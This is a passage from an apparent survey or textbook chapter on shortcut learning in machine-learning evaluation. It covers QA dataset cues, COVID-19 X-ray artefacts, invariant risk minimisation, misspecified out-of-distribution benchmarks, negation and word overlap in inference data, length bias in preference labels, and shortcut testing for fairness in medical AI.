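- are the first name or other entity of the type asked for, such as a person for "who"

Reliance on a shortcut was measured with the method from *Think Twice*, as the percentage by which accuracy on SQuAD's validation questions fell when the shortcut didn't apply.

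The middle column below gives the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau). The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset in turn and measured its average reliance on shortcuts.

| Dataset | Correlation with the shortcut ranking | Reliance after training on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.79% |
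| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (the ordinary test) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

Two datasets have two values each because the paper's figure and table, which are meant to report the same numbers, disagree. TriviaQA comes first whichever values are used.

Ten models form 45 pairs. With a tau of 0.70, the two rankings order about 7 of these pairs differently, and with a tau of 0.09, about 20, close to the 22 or 23 expected from unrelated rankings. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were therefore much worse guides to shortcut reliance than the ordinary SQuAD test, which shares its source with the training data. The top four datasets differ by only a few pairs, which could easily be noise.

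A high tau doesn't guarantee a good choice of model, because it weights disagreements about the best and worst models equally. T5-Large ranks first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions. Its accuracy fell by an average of 4.65% when the shortcuts didn't apply, compared with 3.61% for the model that relied on them least, a version of ELECTRA.

The training experiment suggests why testing on an outside dataset can fail to reveal a shortcut. RoBERTa-Large relied on shortcuts about five times as much after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA as after training on SQuAD, so those datasets must contain cues of the same kind. Of the seven shortcuts the researchers examined, the model relied significantly on three even after training on AdversarialQA, and on four after training on NewsQA. A model that learns such a shortcut from SQuAD may therefore also benefit from it on the outside test.

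The factor of five may be an overestimate. The researchers always used SQuAD questions to measure reliance, and a model trained on TriviaQA is probably less accurate on them, which makes the same absolute gap a larger percentage. Answer length also accounts for about half of the ten original models' average reliance, and *Think Twice* had found that people do worse on the same questions, so some of the measured reliance is due to the questions being harder.

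Shared shortcuts also can't explain the whole pattern. NaturalQuestions was the worst guide, yet training on it produced hardly more reliance than training on SQuAD. TriviaQA was the best guide but one of the two worst training sets. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and those in NaturalQuestions contain references, so a score on either may mostly measure how well a model handles unfamiliar formatting. They found no good explanation for the differences between training sets. Counting how often each shortcut gives the right answer in each dataset would test sharing more directly, but the study doesn't report these rates.

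### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and investigated what they had learned. They used two datasets, each made by combining two single-label sources:

| Dataset | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
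| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 408, from scientific publications and websites | 112,120, from the American NIH hospital |
| II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

Networks trained on dataset I did well on unseen images from dataset I but lost half of their performance on dataset II. Networks trained on dataset II also did well on unseen images from dataset II and poorly on dataset I. This surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer misleading cues in images from a single region.

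The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Two simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network was not the cause. The two datasets might also have defined COVID-19 differently. Published images probably tend to show visible disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. To test this, the researchers relabelled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, so this explanation is unlikely.

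To look for cues, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left/right markers, arrows and other annotations, or the edges of the image. The researchers then edited images by hand, swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

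The new marker raised the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log-odds fell by 5.63. Only four of the random swaps raised the negative image's log-odds more, and none lowered the positive image's log-odds more. Moving the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised its log-odds by 6.57. These results are strong evidence that the network used both cues on these images, but they don't measure the average effect over a whole test set.

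The outside test exposes the marker cue because marker styles differ between hospitals. It misses the positioning cue because positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. A network that relied on positioning would still benefit from it at the new hospitals.

Sex and projection might also be shortcuts shared by both datasets. Projection is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest, which often depends on how ill the patient is. Networks trained to recognise either feature could still recognise it at new hospitals. If COVID-19 patients differed from the others in sex or projection in both datasets, a detector could use that difference in both. The evidence is weaker than for positioning, because it shows only that networks can recognise these features, not that the COVID-19 detectors used them.

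The performance that survived the outside test is therefore an upper limit on real diagnostic skill. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from genuine signs of disease. That is a reasonable inference, since half of the original performance was lost and some of the rest probably came from shared cues, but the study doesn't measure how much.

### Training methods that depend on variation

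Some training methods use differences between sources to remove shortcuts, and they fail for the same reason when the sources don't differ. The best known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues presented in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). In their example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels. Cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another.

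Suppose each country supplies equal numbers of cows and camels, and a picture with grass shows a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. No single prediction from the background is then the best one in both countries. If the animal's shape points to the right answer 75% of the time in both, the best prediction from shape is 75% in both. IRM looks for a representation of the input on which one final classifier is the best possible in every source, which favours shape over background.

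The practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total = Σ over sources s of [loss(s) + λ × slope(s)²]

Here slope(s) is the rate at which the loss in source s changes as all the model's scores are scaled up together. It is zero if the model's confidence is right for that source. The setting λ controls the penalty's strength.

Suppose a model looks only at the background and gives a probability of 85% to "cow" on grass and to "camel" elsewhere. A probability of 85% is a log-odds score of 1.73. For this model,

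slope(s) = 1.73 × (0.85 − q(s))

With agreement rates of 80% and 90%, the slopes are about +0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty is λ × 0.015. With a rate of 85% in both countries, both slopes and the penalty are zero, and IRM then does nothing to favor shape. The same happens if someone shuffles the two collections together before training, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues warn that shuffling destroys the information that separates stable correlations from accidental ones.

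In practice, a small difference in one cue may not be enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a simplified model in which some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others have a relationship that varies by source. In the linear case, IRM finds the right classifier if there are more sources than dimensions of varying features. With fewer sources, its solution relies on the varying features. A collection of 17 datasets, like Fomin's malicious prompts, would allow for at most 16 such dimensions, and text from different datasets probably varies in many more ways. In the non-linear case, the paper shows that a classifier can almost perfectly satisfy IRM's objective and behave correctly on the training sources, yet still rely on the varying features when a new source differs enough from them.

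Tests on existing datasets were also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets with several sources each, and reported that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods.

IRM does much better when researchers build the sources to differ. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created shortcuts in three text datasets in three ways:

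- They inserted words that usually matched the label.
- They inserted words that depended on a hidden factor, which also influenced the label.
- They kept more of the items in which an existing feature matched the label.

For the first and third methods, the agreement rates in the two training sources were 70% and 90%. On the test data, where the correlation was reversed, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training sources, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate, because it did not use a cue that worked there.

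The researchers also varied the gap between the sources. Even small gaps helped, and larger ones tended to help more, but with no gap IRM became ordinary training. The shortcut's origin mattered less than whether comparing the sources showed that it was unstable. The setting was favourable, since the researchers designed the sources and trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model.

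Grunenwald and colleagues also cite earlier work on MultiNLI in which IRM helped little when the sources were genres, such as fiction and government reports. It helped more when researchers constructed sources with different amounts of a known bias. A likely reason is that the genres shared a shortcut, since crowd workers wrote the hypotheses the same way for every genre.

The direction of the correlation may matter as well as its strength. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports an experiment on handwritten digits, with colour as the cue, in which several training methods failed on a source where the colour correlation was reversed. Adding a training source with a weaker correlation in the usual direction did not fix this, but adding one with a reversed correlation brought accuracy on the worst source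 much closer to the typical level.

A shared shortcut also makes it hard to choose IRM's penalty weight, λ, because a smaller λ will usually score better on validation data that contain the same cue. DeGrave and colleagues point out that methods that try to hide the source from the model don't work when each source has a single label, because hiding the source then also hides the label.

### When an outside test can reveal a shortcut

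A difference in agreement rate between training and test data may still be too small to reveal a shortcut. Li (2026) shows this in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* for a classifier with two inputs, a genuine signal and a cue. Each input indicates the right label some of the time, and their errors are independent. The trained classifier follows whichever input is more reliable in the training data.

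In Li's example, the signal matches the label 77.5% of the time in every source, and the cue matches it 90% of the time in training, so the classifier follows the cue. Its accuracy on a new source then equals how often the cue matches the label there. Li simulated the first and last rows of this table, and the middle row follows from the same formula.

| Agreement rate in the withheld source | Accuracy of the cue-follower | Accuracy from the genuine signal |
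| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 85% | 77.5% |
| 65% | 65% | 77.5% |
| 35% | 35% | 77.5% |

In the first row, the shortcut's accuracy falls only from 90% to 85%, which is still higher than the intended rule's. An auditor who ranked models on this source would choose the one that uses the shortcut. The shortcut does worse than the intended rule only when the agreement rate falls below 77.5%, and worse than guessing only when it falls below 50%.

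Li also shows that a classifier can rely partly on a cue without making any errors. If the signal is perfect, training still gives the cue some weight, but never enough to override the signal, so the classifier is only less confident on cue-conflicting items. Auditors who can see a model's scores should therefore compare them as well as its errors.

Many widely used tests of generalisation may not meet this condition. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examine a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which, across many models, accuracy on outside data rises with accuracy on data like the training set. Researchers had taken this as a sign that shortcuts do little harm in practice. The paper argues that the outside data are often at fault. If a cue still helps on the outside test, the models that exploit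 it most will do best on both tests. The researchers call such a benchmark misspecified because it can't measure the robustness it is meant to measure.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a change of data reveals reliance on a cue. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, in which the cue's correlation with the label is reversed in the outside data or is much weaker relative to noise. Under these conditions, models no longer show "accuracy on the line", the strong correlation between their accuracy on the original data and on the outside data. When Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and *WILDS*, most still showed this correlation.

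This offers another explanation for the DomainBed result. The specialised methods may have had no advantage because the tests rarely penalised models for using the cues that these methods remove. The analysis by Rosenfeld and colleagues suggests that the methods are also weak, and both explanations could be true. Accuracy on the line is a reason to doubt that the benchmark can detect a shortcut. It doesn't prove that the models share one, since it would also appear on a benchmark with no usable cue.

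### Choosing sources where the cue fails

An auditor who suspects a cue can measure the cue's agreement rate in each candidate source before testing any models, and choose sources where the rate is low, preferably below 50%. In the example at the start of this section, a source with a rate of 20% separates two models that scored 80% on every other source. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change how the data arise. For the chest-tube cue, a hospital could supply X-rays taken before treatment, when even patients with collapsed lungs have no tube.

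Each suspected cue needs its own check. The second COVID-19 dataset had different markers from the first but the same difference in positioning, so it was a good test for the markers but a poor one for positioning. A source with a reversed cue might also be harder for unrelated reasons, so the earlier checks for difficulty still apply.

When every source shares the shortcut, the best option is to test within each source. If the cue agrees with the correct label on 90% of items in every source, five sources of 400 items each contain 200 cue-conflicting items in total, and an auditor can average the gaps found within each source. If the cue agrees with the label on every item, someone has to write conflicting items or edit existing ones to create them.

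Changing the label can help too. DeGrave and colleagues suggest training networks to grade the severity of COVID-19 signs in an X-ray instead of detecting the disease. Severity varies among the patients in a COVID-19 collection, so recognising the collection would no longer be enough to predict the label. A network could still use cues that correlate with severity, such as the X-ray projection.

All of these tests, except the change of label, require the auditor to already suspect a cue. OODSelect, a method presented in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), works without one. It searches an outside test set for groups of items on which the models that do better on ordinary data do worse. It found such groups in widely used benchmarks, some with more than half of the test items, even though the full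 test sets showed accuracy on the line. Because the method searches for this pattern, an auditor should confirm it with models not used in the search, then inspect the items to work out which cue they share. OODSelect can't find a cue that works on every item in the outside test.

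## When the cue helps to determine the label

A cue can also predict the label in every source because it helps determine the right answer. The word "not" often turns a statement that fits the facts into one that contradicts them, whoever wrote it. Its association with contradiction should therefore persist when the data are split by source, when one source is left out for testing, and when new datasets are added. That stability doesn't show that a model has the intended capability, because a model that has learned only the association will still misclassify many sentences.

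Editing the cue is also less informative. In earlier examples, such as recompressing a photograph, the edit didn't change the right answer, so a change in the model's output suggested a shortcut. Deleting "not" often changes the right answer, and in those cases the model's output should change as well.

Some cues determine the label completely. Suppose a benchmark meant to measure long division asks whether large numbers are divisible by 5. A model that checks only whether the last digit is 0 or 5 gets every item right. Error analysis can't detect this shortcut because cue-conflicting items are impossible, since no number ending in 7, for instance, is divisible by 5. The designer would have to change the task, for example by asking for the quotient. If the benchmark is instead meant to measure knowledge of divisibility rules, checking the last digit is the intended capability.

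### Negation, age and length

Negation is part of the task in natural language inference. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an example in which the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". Without the "not", the hypothesis would not contradict the premise, so a reader has to use the word. A model makes a mistake only if it uses the word and ignores the rest of the text, for example by answering "contradiction" when both sentences contain the same negation.

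Age affects the true outcome in many medical tasks, but it may not be what a test should measure. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) discuss models that predict Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Age is a recognised risk factor, so a model that infers a patient's age from the scan will predict better, and this should hold at other hospitals too. The researchers argue that a clinical model should use age and that training it to ignore age would make it worse. But if a benchmark is meant to measure how well a model recognises diseased tissue, good guesses based on age will inflate the model's score.

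A model can also give a relevant cue too much weight, though this is hard to establish. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* presents a model that uses patients' scans and age to predict how long they will survive. Age had a correlation of −0.471 with predicted survival but only −0.283 with true survival, which the paper describes as a possible sign of over-reliance. This is weak evidence because true survival also depends on many things that no model can predict, so even an ideal model's predictions would correlate more strongly with age than true survival does. If the model used age correctly, the expected correlation between age and predicted survival would be −0.283 divided by the correlation between predicted and true survival. If predicted and true survival had a correlation of 0.6, the result would be about −0.471 without any over-reliance.

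Length is a different problem, because it can affect an annotator's judgement without affecting the truth.

### Length in human preference labels

Many tests of chatbots have no answer key. Instead, people compare two responses to the same request, and the one they prefer is labelled as better. If people favour longer responses, a model that simply picks the longer one will often match the labels, and those matches will appear as correct in an error table based on them.

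*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate of how well length alone predicts human choices between responses. A language model that applied a preference for longer responses matched 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those in PRISM, two large collections of comparisons. This is modestly better than guessing, and longer responses may sometimes be better.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work for 30 tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) by varying its instructions. Fifty-one lawyers compared the outputs in pairs and preferred the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. That output was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so only about 11 of the 1,530 comparisons were cue-conflicting.

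The researchers kept each excellent output and regenerated the weaker one to be longer than it. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the target for the new version was 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 new judgements. Their preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang's team then split the original preference into a part Q, due to everything except length, and a part L, due to length. If reversing the lengths reverses only L,

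before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Solving these equations gives L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

This experiment shows that lawyers' choices depend on something that changes with length, but it does not show that this dependence is a bias. Yang and colleagues point out that the longer versions may contain more useful analysis, and that regenerating an output may change its quality in other ways. In the original comparisons, the lawyers were not more likely to choose the longer output when the gap in length was larger. They chose the output of higher intended quality 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

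To separate bias from quality, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same preferences. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares preferences between medical responses with separate ratings of their safety. The preferred responses were systematically longer but tended to have lower safety ratings. The extra length evidently did not reflect greater safety, though it may have reflected other qualities that readers value.

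Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a correct answer can be short or long. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences, on a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. By the paper's standard, a reward model can be sensitive to length, but verbosity alone should not make it score an incorrect answer above a correct one.

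In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard during training. They argue that a longer preferred response is harmless if the reward model still prefers it after its length and formatting have been neutralised. Their method edits the preferred response in this way and gives less weight to pairs where the edit changes the model's scores a lot. On the hard part of one benchmark, where surface cues are less reliable, a small reward model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%. Guessing between two responses would also score 50%, so the method seems to have removed the model's reliance on misleading cues without teaching it to recognise the better response.

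### Should any single word predict the label?

Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal. In an example from *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), the tide is correlated with how bright the night is because both depend on the moon. By that standard, the link between "not" and contradiction is at least partly genuine. Researchers who study language benchmarks disagree about whether it should count as spurious anyway.

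In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means

P(positive | "amazing") = 0.5

and the same for every other word. Their reason is that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negative or sarcastic review and doesn't judge the review by that word alone. For tasks that test language understanding, they therefore treat every simple correlation between a single feature and the label as spurious.

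They concede that real film reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive, and that a system built only to classify reviews accurately should use this correlation. But they think designers should remove it from tests of understanding.

They also offer a simple model of how such correlations arise. Suppose a dataset's author draws reviews from a perfectly balanced pool but discards negative reviews containing "amazing" with probability r. Then

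P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the result is 67%. Collecting more reviews from the same author only makes the estimate settle more firmly on 67%.

Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this criterion mixes up two properties. A feature is informative if it helps predict the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature would not change the label.

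Suppose a set of short restaurant reviews was written by people who like pizza and dislike sushi. If 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, the word "pizza" helps predict the sentiment. But changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the sentiment the same, so the label does not depend on which food is named. A model that learned this correlation would fail on reviews by people who prefer sushi.

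The reverse can happen too. Suppose these four kinds of review are equally common:

| | "delicious" | "disgusting" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "was" | Positive | Negative |
| "wasn't" | Negative | Positive |

Each word appears equally often with both labels, so no single word helps predict the label, and the reviews satisfy Gardner's criterion. But changing any one of these words reverses the sentiment.

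To satisfy the criterion, half of all reviews would have to contain a negation, but real reviewers use negation less often. If 90% of both positive and negative reviews use "was", the word "wasn't" is still uninformative, but a review containing "delicious" is positive 90% of the time, even though nobody has introduced a bias in any ordinary sense. A richer grammar would add more conditions to the criterion, and Eisenstein concludes that natural datasets will almost never meet them all.

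Neither informativeness nor invariance explains why researchers distrust "wasn't" but accept "delicious" as evidence of sentiment. Changing either word reverses the sentiment, and a designer could balance the data to make either uninformative. Eisenstein argues that only knowledge of the task can justify treating them differently. The clearest targets for removal are features like "pizza", which help predict the label even though changing them doesn't change it.

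This is a better guide to what an auditor should remove, but Gardner's criterion is easier to apply. It only requires counting how often a word occurs with each label, whereas establishing invariance requires someone to judge edited items. The statistical test from *Competency Problems* is a reasonable way to find candidates, as long as an auditor doesn't treat every flagged word as a flaw.

### Necessity and sufficiency

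Joshi and colleagues divide cues more finely, using two probabilities from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) had applied the same probabilities to images. In its example, a dog's face is sufficient for the label "dog", while grass in the background is not. Once a model has detected the face, it can assign the label without also detecting that the animal has four legs.

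For a feature x and a label y, the probability of necessity is

PN = P(the label would stop being y if x were changed | the item has x and its label is y)

and the probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(the label would become y if x were added | the item lacks x and its label is not y)

An invented example pairs the premise "A dog is sleeping in the garden" with 30 hypotheses of four kinds. The feature is the word "not", and the label of interest is contradiction.

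| Hypothesis | Items | Label | Label after adding or removing "not" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dog is not asleep | 8 | Contradiction | Implied |
| The dog is running and is not tired | 2 | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The dog is asleep | 5 | Implied | Contradiction |
| The dog is brown | 15 | Neither | Neither |

Ten items contain "not" and are contradictions. Removing the word changes the label of eight, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 8 / 10 = 0.8. Twenty items lack the word and are not contradictions. Adding it turns five of them into contradictions, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 5 / 20 = 0.25.

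Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which is 0.75 here. They divide spurious features into those that are irrelevant, with a low PN, and those that are necessary but not sufficient, with a high PN. A model should ignore irrelevant features, such as an exclamation mark, and should use necessary ones, but only together with the rest of the item.

To estimate the probability of necessity (PN) for real inference data, the researchers had a language model replace the feature with other text that fitted the sentence, then labelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences and 0 for punctuation. With only 20 examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 is too small to be meaningful, but the contrast with punctuation is clear.

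The definition of spuriousness sometimes gives odd results. In the restaurant table, adding a negation to "was delicious" always makes the review negative. Negation therefore has a PS of 1 for the negative label and isn't spurious by this definition, although a rule based on negation alone would be right only half the time. One of the paper's synthetic tasks has the same structure, yet the paper calls its feature spurious. This flaw doesn't affect the distinction between necessary and irrelevant features.

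PN also depends on which word is used as the replacement. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and breaks the inference, but a synonym would reduce the overlap and leave the inference intact. This helps to explain why Ravuru and Srivastava still class word overlap as spurious. Their edits are meant to preserve the meaning, yet removing overlap in this way lowered the classifiers' probability of "implied" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. A good model should respond to the lost overlap only when the new word changes the meaning.

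### What happens when researchers remove the cue

Joshi and colleagues compared a necessary cue, word overlap, with an irrelevant one, "!!", in a RoBERTa-large model trained on MultiNLI. They added "!!" to a quarter of the hypotheses, and 90% of those were labelled "neither".

They first balanced the training data so that neither cue predicted the label. They then removed each cue from the model's internal representation by repeatedly training a linear classifier to detect the cue and deleting the direction it used, until the cue was hard to detect. Removing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the worst-affected items, such as high-overlap pairs whose hypothesis does not follow. Removing "!!" had no significant effect.

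This fits the theory, since a model can't understand how two sentences relate if it can't tell which words they share. But removing overlap from a representation with 1,024 dimensions took about 300 rounds, and the procedure may have caused some of the damage by deleting other information too.

Balancing the data also affected the two cues differently. Joshi's team trained one model only on pairs with high overlap, where more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, and tested it on pairs where less than 20% do. All the labels were equally common in both groups, so overlap could not help the model predict the label. It still did poorly on the low-overlap pairs, especially those where the hypothesis follows from the premise. The same experiment with "!!" produced no large difference.

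The gap probably arises because the two groups require different skills. Someone who knows that "whole" means "entire" can see that "It stayed cold for the whole week" implies "It stayed cold for the entire week". Inferring that a man who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires knowledge of the world. An auditor who found such a gap in an error table could easily mistake it for evidence of a shortcut.

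Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, conclude more generally that in many cases balancing doesn't remove only the unwanted dependency, and that it can interfere with other remedies. They recommend working out how the variables affect one another before changing the data.

Detecting a necessary cue inside a model is not evidence of a shortcut. To understand "not good", for example, a model has to represent the "not". After balancing, overlap was about as easy to extract from the model as before, with a score of 3.6 compared with 3.5, while the score for "!!" fell from 47.6 to 10.2.

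Tests that hold the cue fixed can also give different results. RoBERTa-large correctly labeled only 56.2% of the word-overlap pairs in HANS whose premise does not entail the hypothesis, but 93.6% of the non-entailed MultiNLI pairs with high overlap. Changing the label while keeping the overlap requires changing something else, and HANS often uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive. Its lower score may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. The MultiNLI score may also be too high, because those pairs could contain other cues to the label, including negation.

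### Shortcut testing

Medical researchers face the same difficulty with age, which is linked to many diseases and visible in many scans. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They vary how much information about age a model contains and see whether its fairness changes as a result.

Their main example is a network that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in the NIH chest X-rays. The test works as follows:

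1. Add a second output to the network that predicts the patient's age. During training, adjust how strongly this output affects the shared part of the network. A positive setting makes the network represent age more clearly, and a negative one makes it suppress age.
2. Train many versions. The researchers used 25 settings and five random starts for each, giving 125 models.
3. Freeze each model's shared part and train a simple predictor of age on it. A larger average error means that the model contains less information about age.
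4. Measure unfairness by how steeply the true-positive and false-positive rates change with age.
5. Correlate the age error with the unfairness, leaving out models with an AUC below 0.8.

A negative correlation means models with less information about age are fairer, which the researchers take as a sign of a shortcut. They ran the test on the original data and on two altered versions. In the biased version, they removed images until patients with effusion were about 11 years older on average than those without. In the balanced version, the two groups' ages roughly matched. They also tested a model that recognises acne in photographs of skin.

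| Data | Average age gap between labels | Correlation | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | Yes (p = 0.016) |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Effusion, balanced | Close to 0 | 0.116 | No (p = 0.22) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | No (p = 0.075) |

The test responded as it should when the researchers strengthened or removed the link between age and effusion. The biased data also show why an overall score is a poor guide. They gave a slightly higher average AUC than the original data (0.901 compared with 0.882), but the models were much less fair.

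The amount of age information in a model was also a poor guide to how much its error rate varied with age. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

The acne result is harder to interpret and is best described as inconclusive. The model was clearly unfair by age, and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the reason. Acne may look different in older patients, for example. But the correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and the difference could easily be chance.

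Statistical significance also depends on how many models the researchers train, so with enough models even a trivial relationship would be significant. As Brown's team acknowledge, the test shows whether a shortcut is statistically present but not how much it matters. It also requires a reliable measure of fairness and an intervention that changes the age information over a wide range.

Most researchers define a shortcut by its reliance on an irrelevant or unstable cue. For shortcut testing, Brown and colleagues introduced a different definition, in which a shortcut is an effect of an attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. A model's use of age can therefore be a shortcut even if age does affect the disease. Someone also has to decide how much improvement is considerable. In the original effusion data, suppressing age made the models slightly fairer but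 less accurate, so two hospitals could reasonably disagree about whether that use of age was a shortcut.

The choice was easier in another of their examples, a model that detects an enlarged heart, because some versions of the model were fairer than the original and just as accurate. Unfairness between Black and white patients increased with the amount of information about race (a correlation of 0.469, positive because this test measured how well race could be predicted).

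### What data cannot settle

Two datasets can have the same pattern of correlations and need opposite treatment. Jones and colleagues compare the link between age and Alzheimer's disease with a link between race and the results of skin biopsies. The skin biopsy link might arise because some groups have worse access to a dermatologist, which affects who appears in the data. In both datasets, the disease is more common in one group, and a model can use the group to improve its score. The data alone can't show that one link reflects biology and the other access to care.

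Their rule of thumb is to imagine an unbiased version of the setting where the model will be used and ask whether the link would still exist. The link with age would remain, while the one created by unequal access would disappear. The rule makes the vague question of whether a link is spurious more specific by tying it to the model's intended use, but the answer still depends on medical knowledge and on what people consider fair.

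An ordinary test score can't provide the answer either. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, consider methods that remove information about an attribute from a model. They prove that, if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, such a method can't remove information that ordinary training would have used without losing some that is useful for predicting the label. The proof assumes ideal training with unlimited data. Under that assumption, ordinary training uses the attribute only if it helps to predict the label, so removing it loses useful information. Removing a useful cue will therefore tend to lower the score on a random test split, whether or not the cue was legitimate.

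Labels can also be wrong for one group. Jones and Glocker relabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one patient group as negative, trained models on the result and tested them against the correct labels. Accuracy fell significantly only in datasets where a network could easily recognise the group, with an AUC above 0.9. They could measure this drop because they had kept the correct labels. A model that had learned to underdiagnose the group would have looked more accurate if they had tested it against labels with the same errors.

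A benchmark's designers have to state which uses of a cue count as part of the capability being measured. If a brain-scan benchmark is meant to measure how well a model predicts a patient's future health, the model should get credit for using age. If it is meant to measure how well the model recognizes diseased tissue, the designers can compare only patients of similar age, just as a within-source AUC compares only patients from the same hospital. For preference labels, they have to decide whether the goal is to predict what people will choose or to identify the better response. A response's length is legitimate evidence of what people will choose, even when it is misleading about which response is better.
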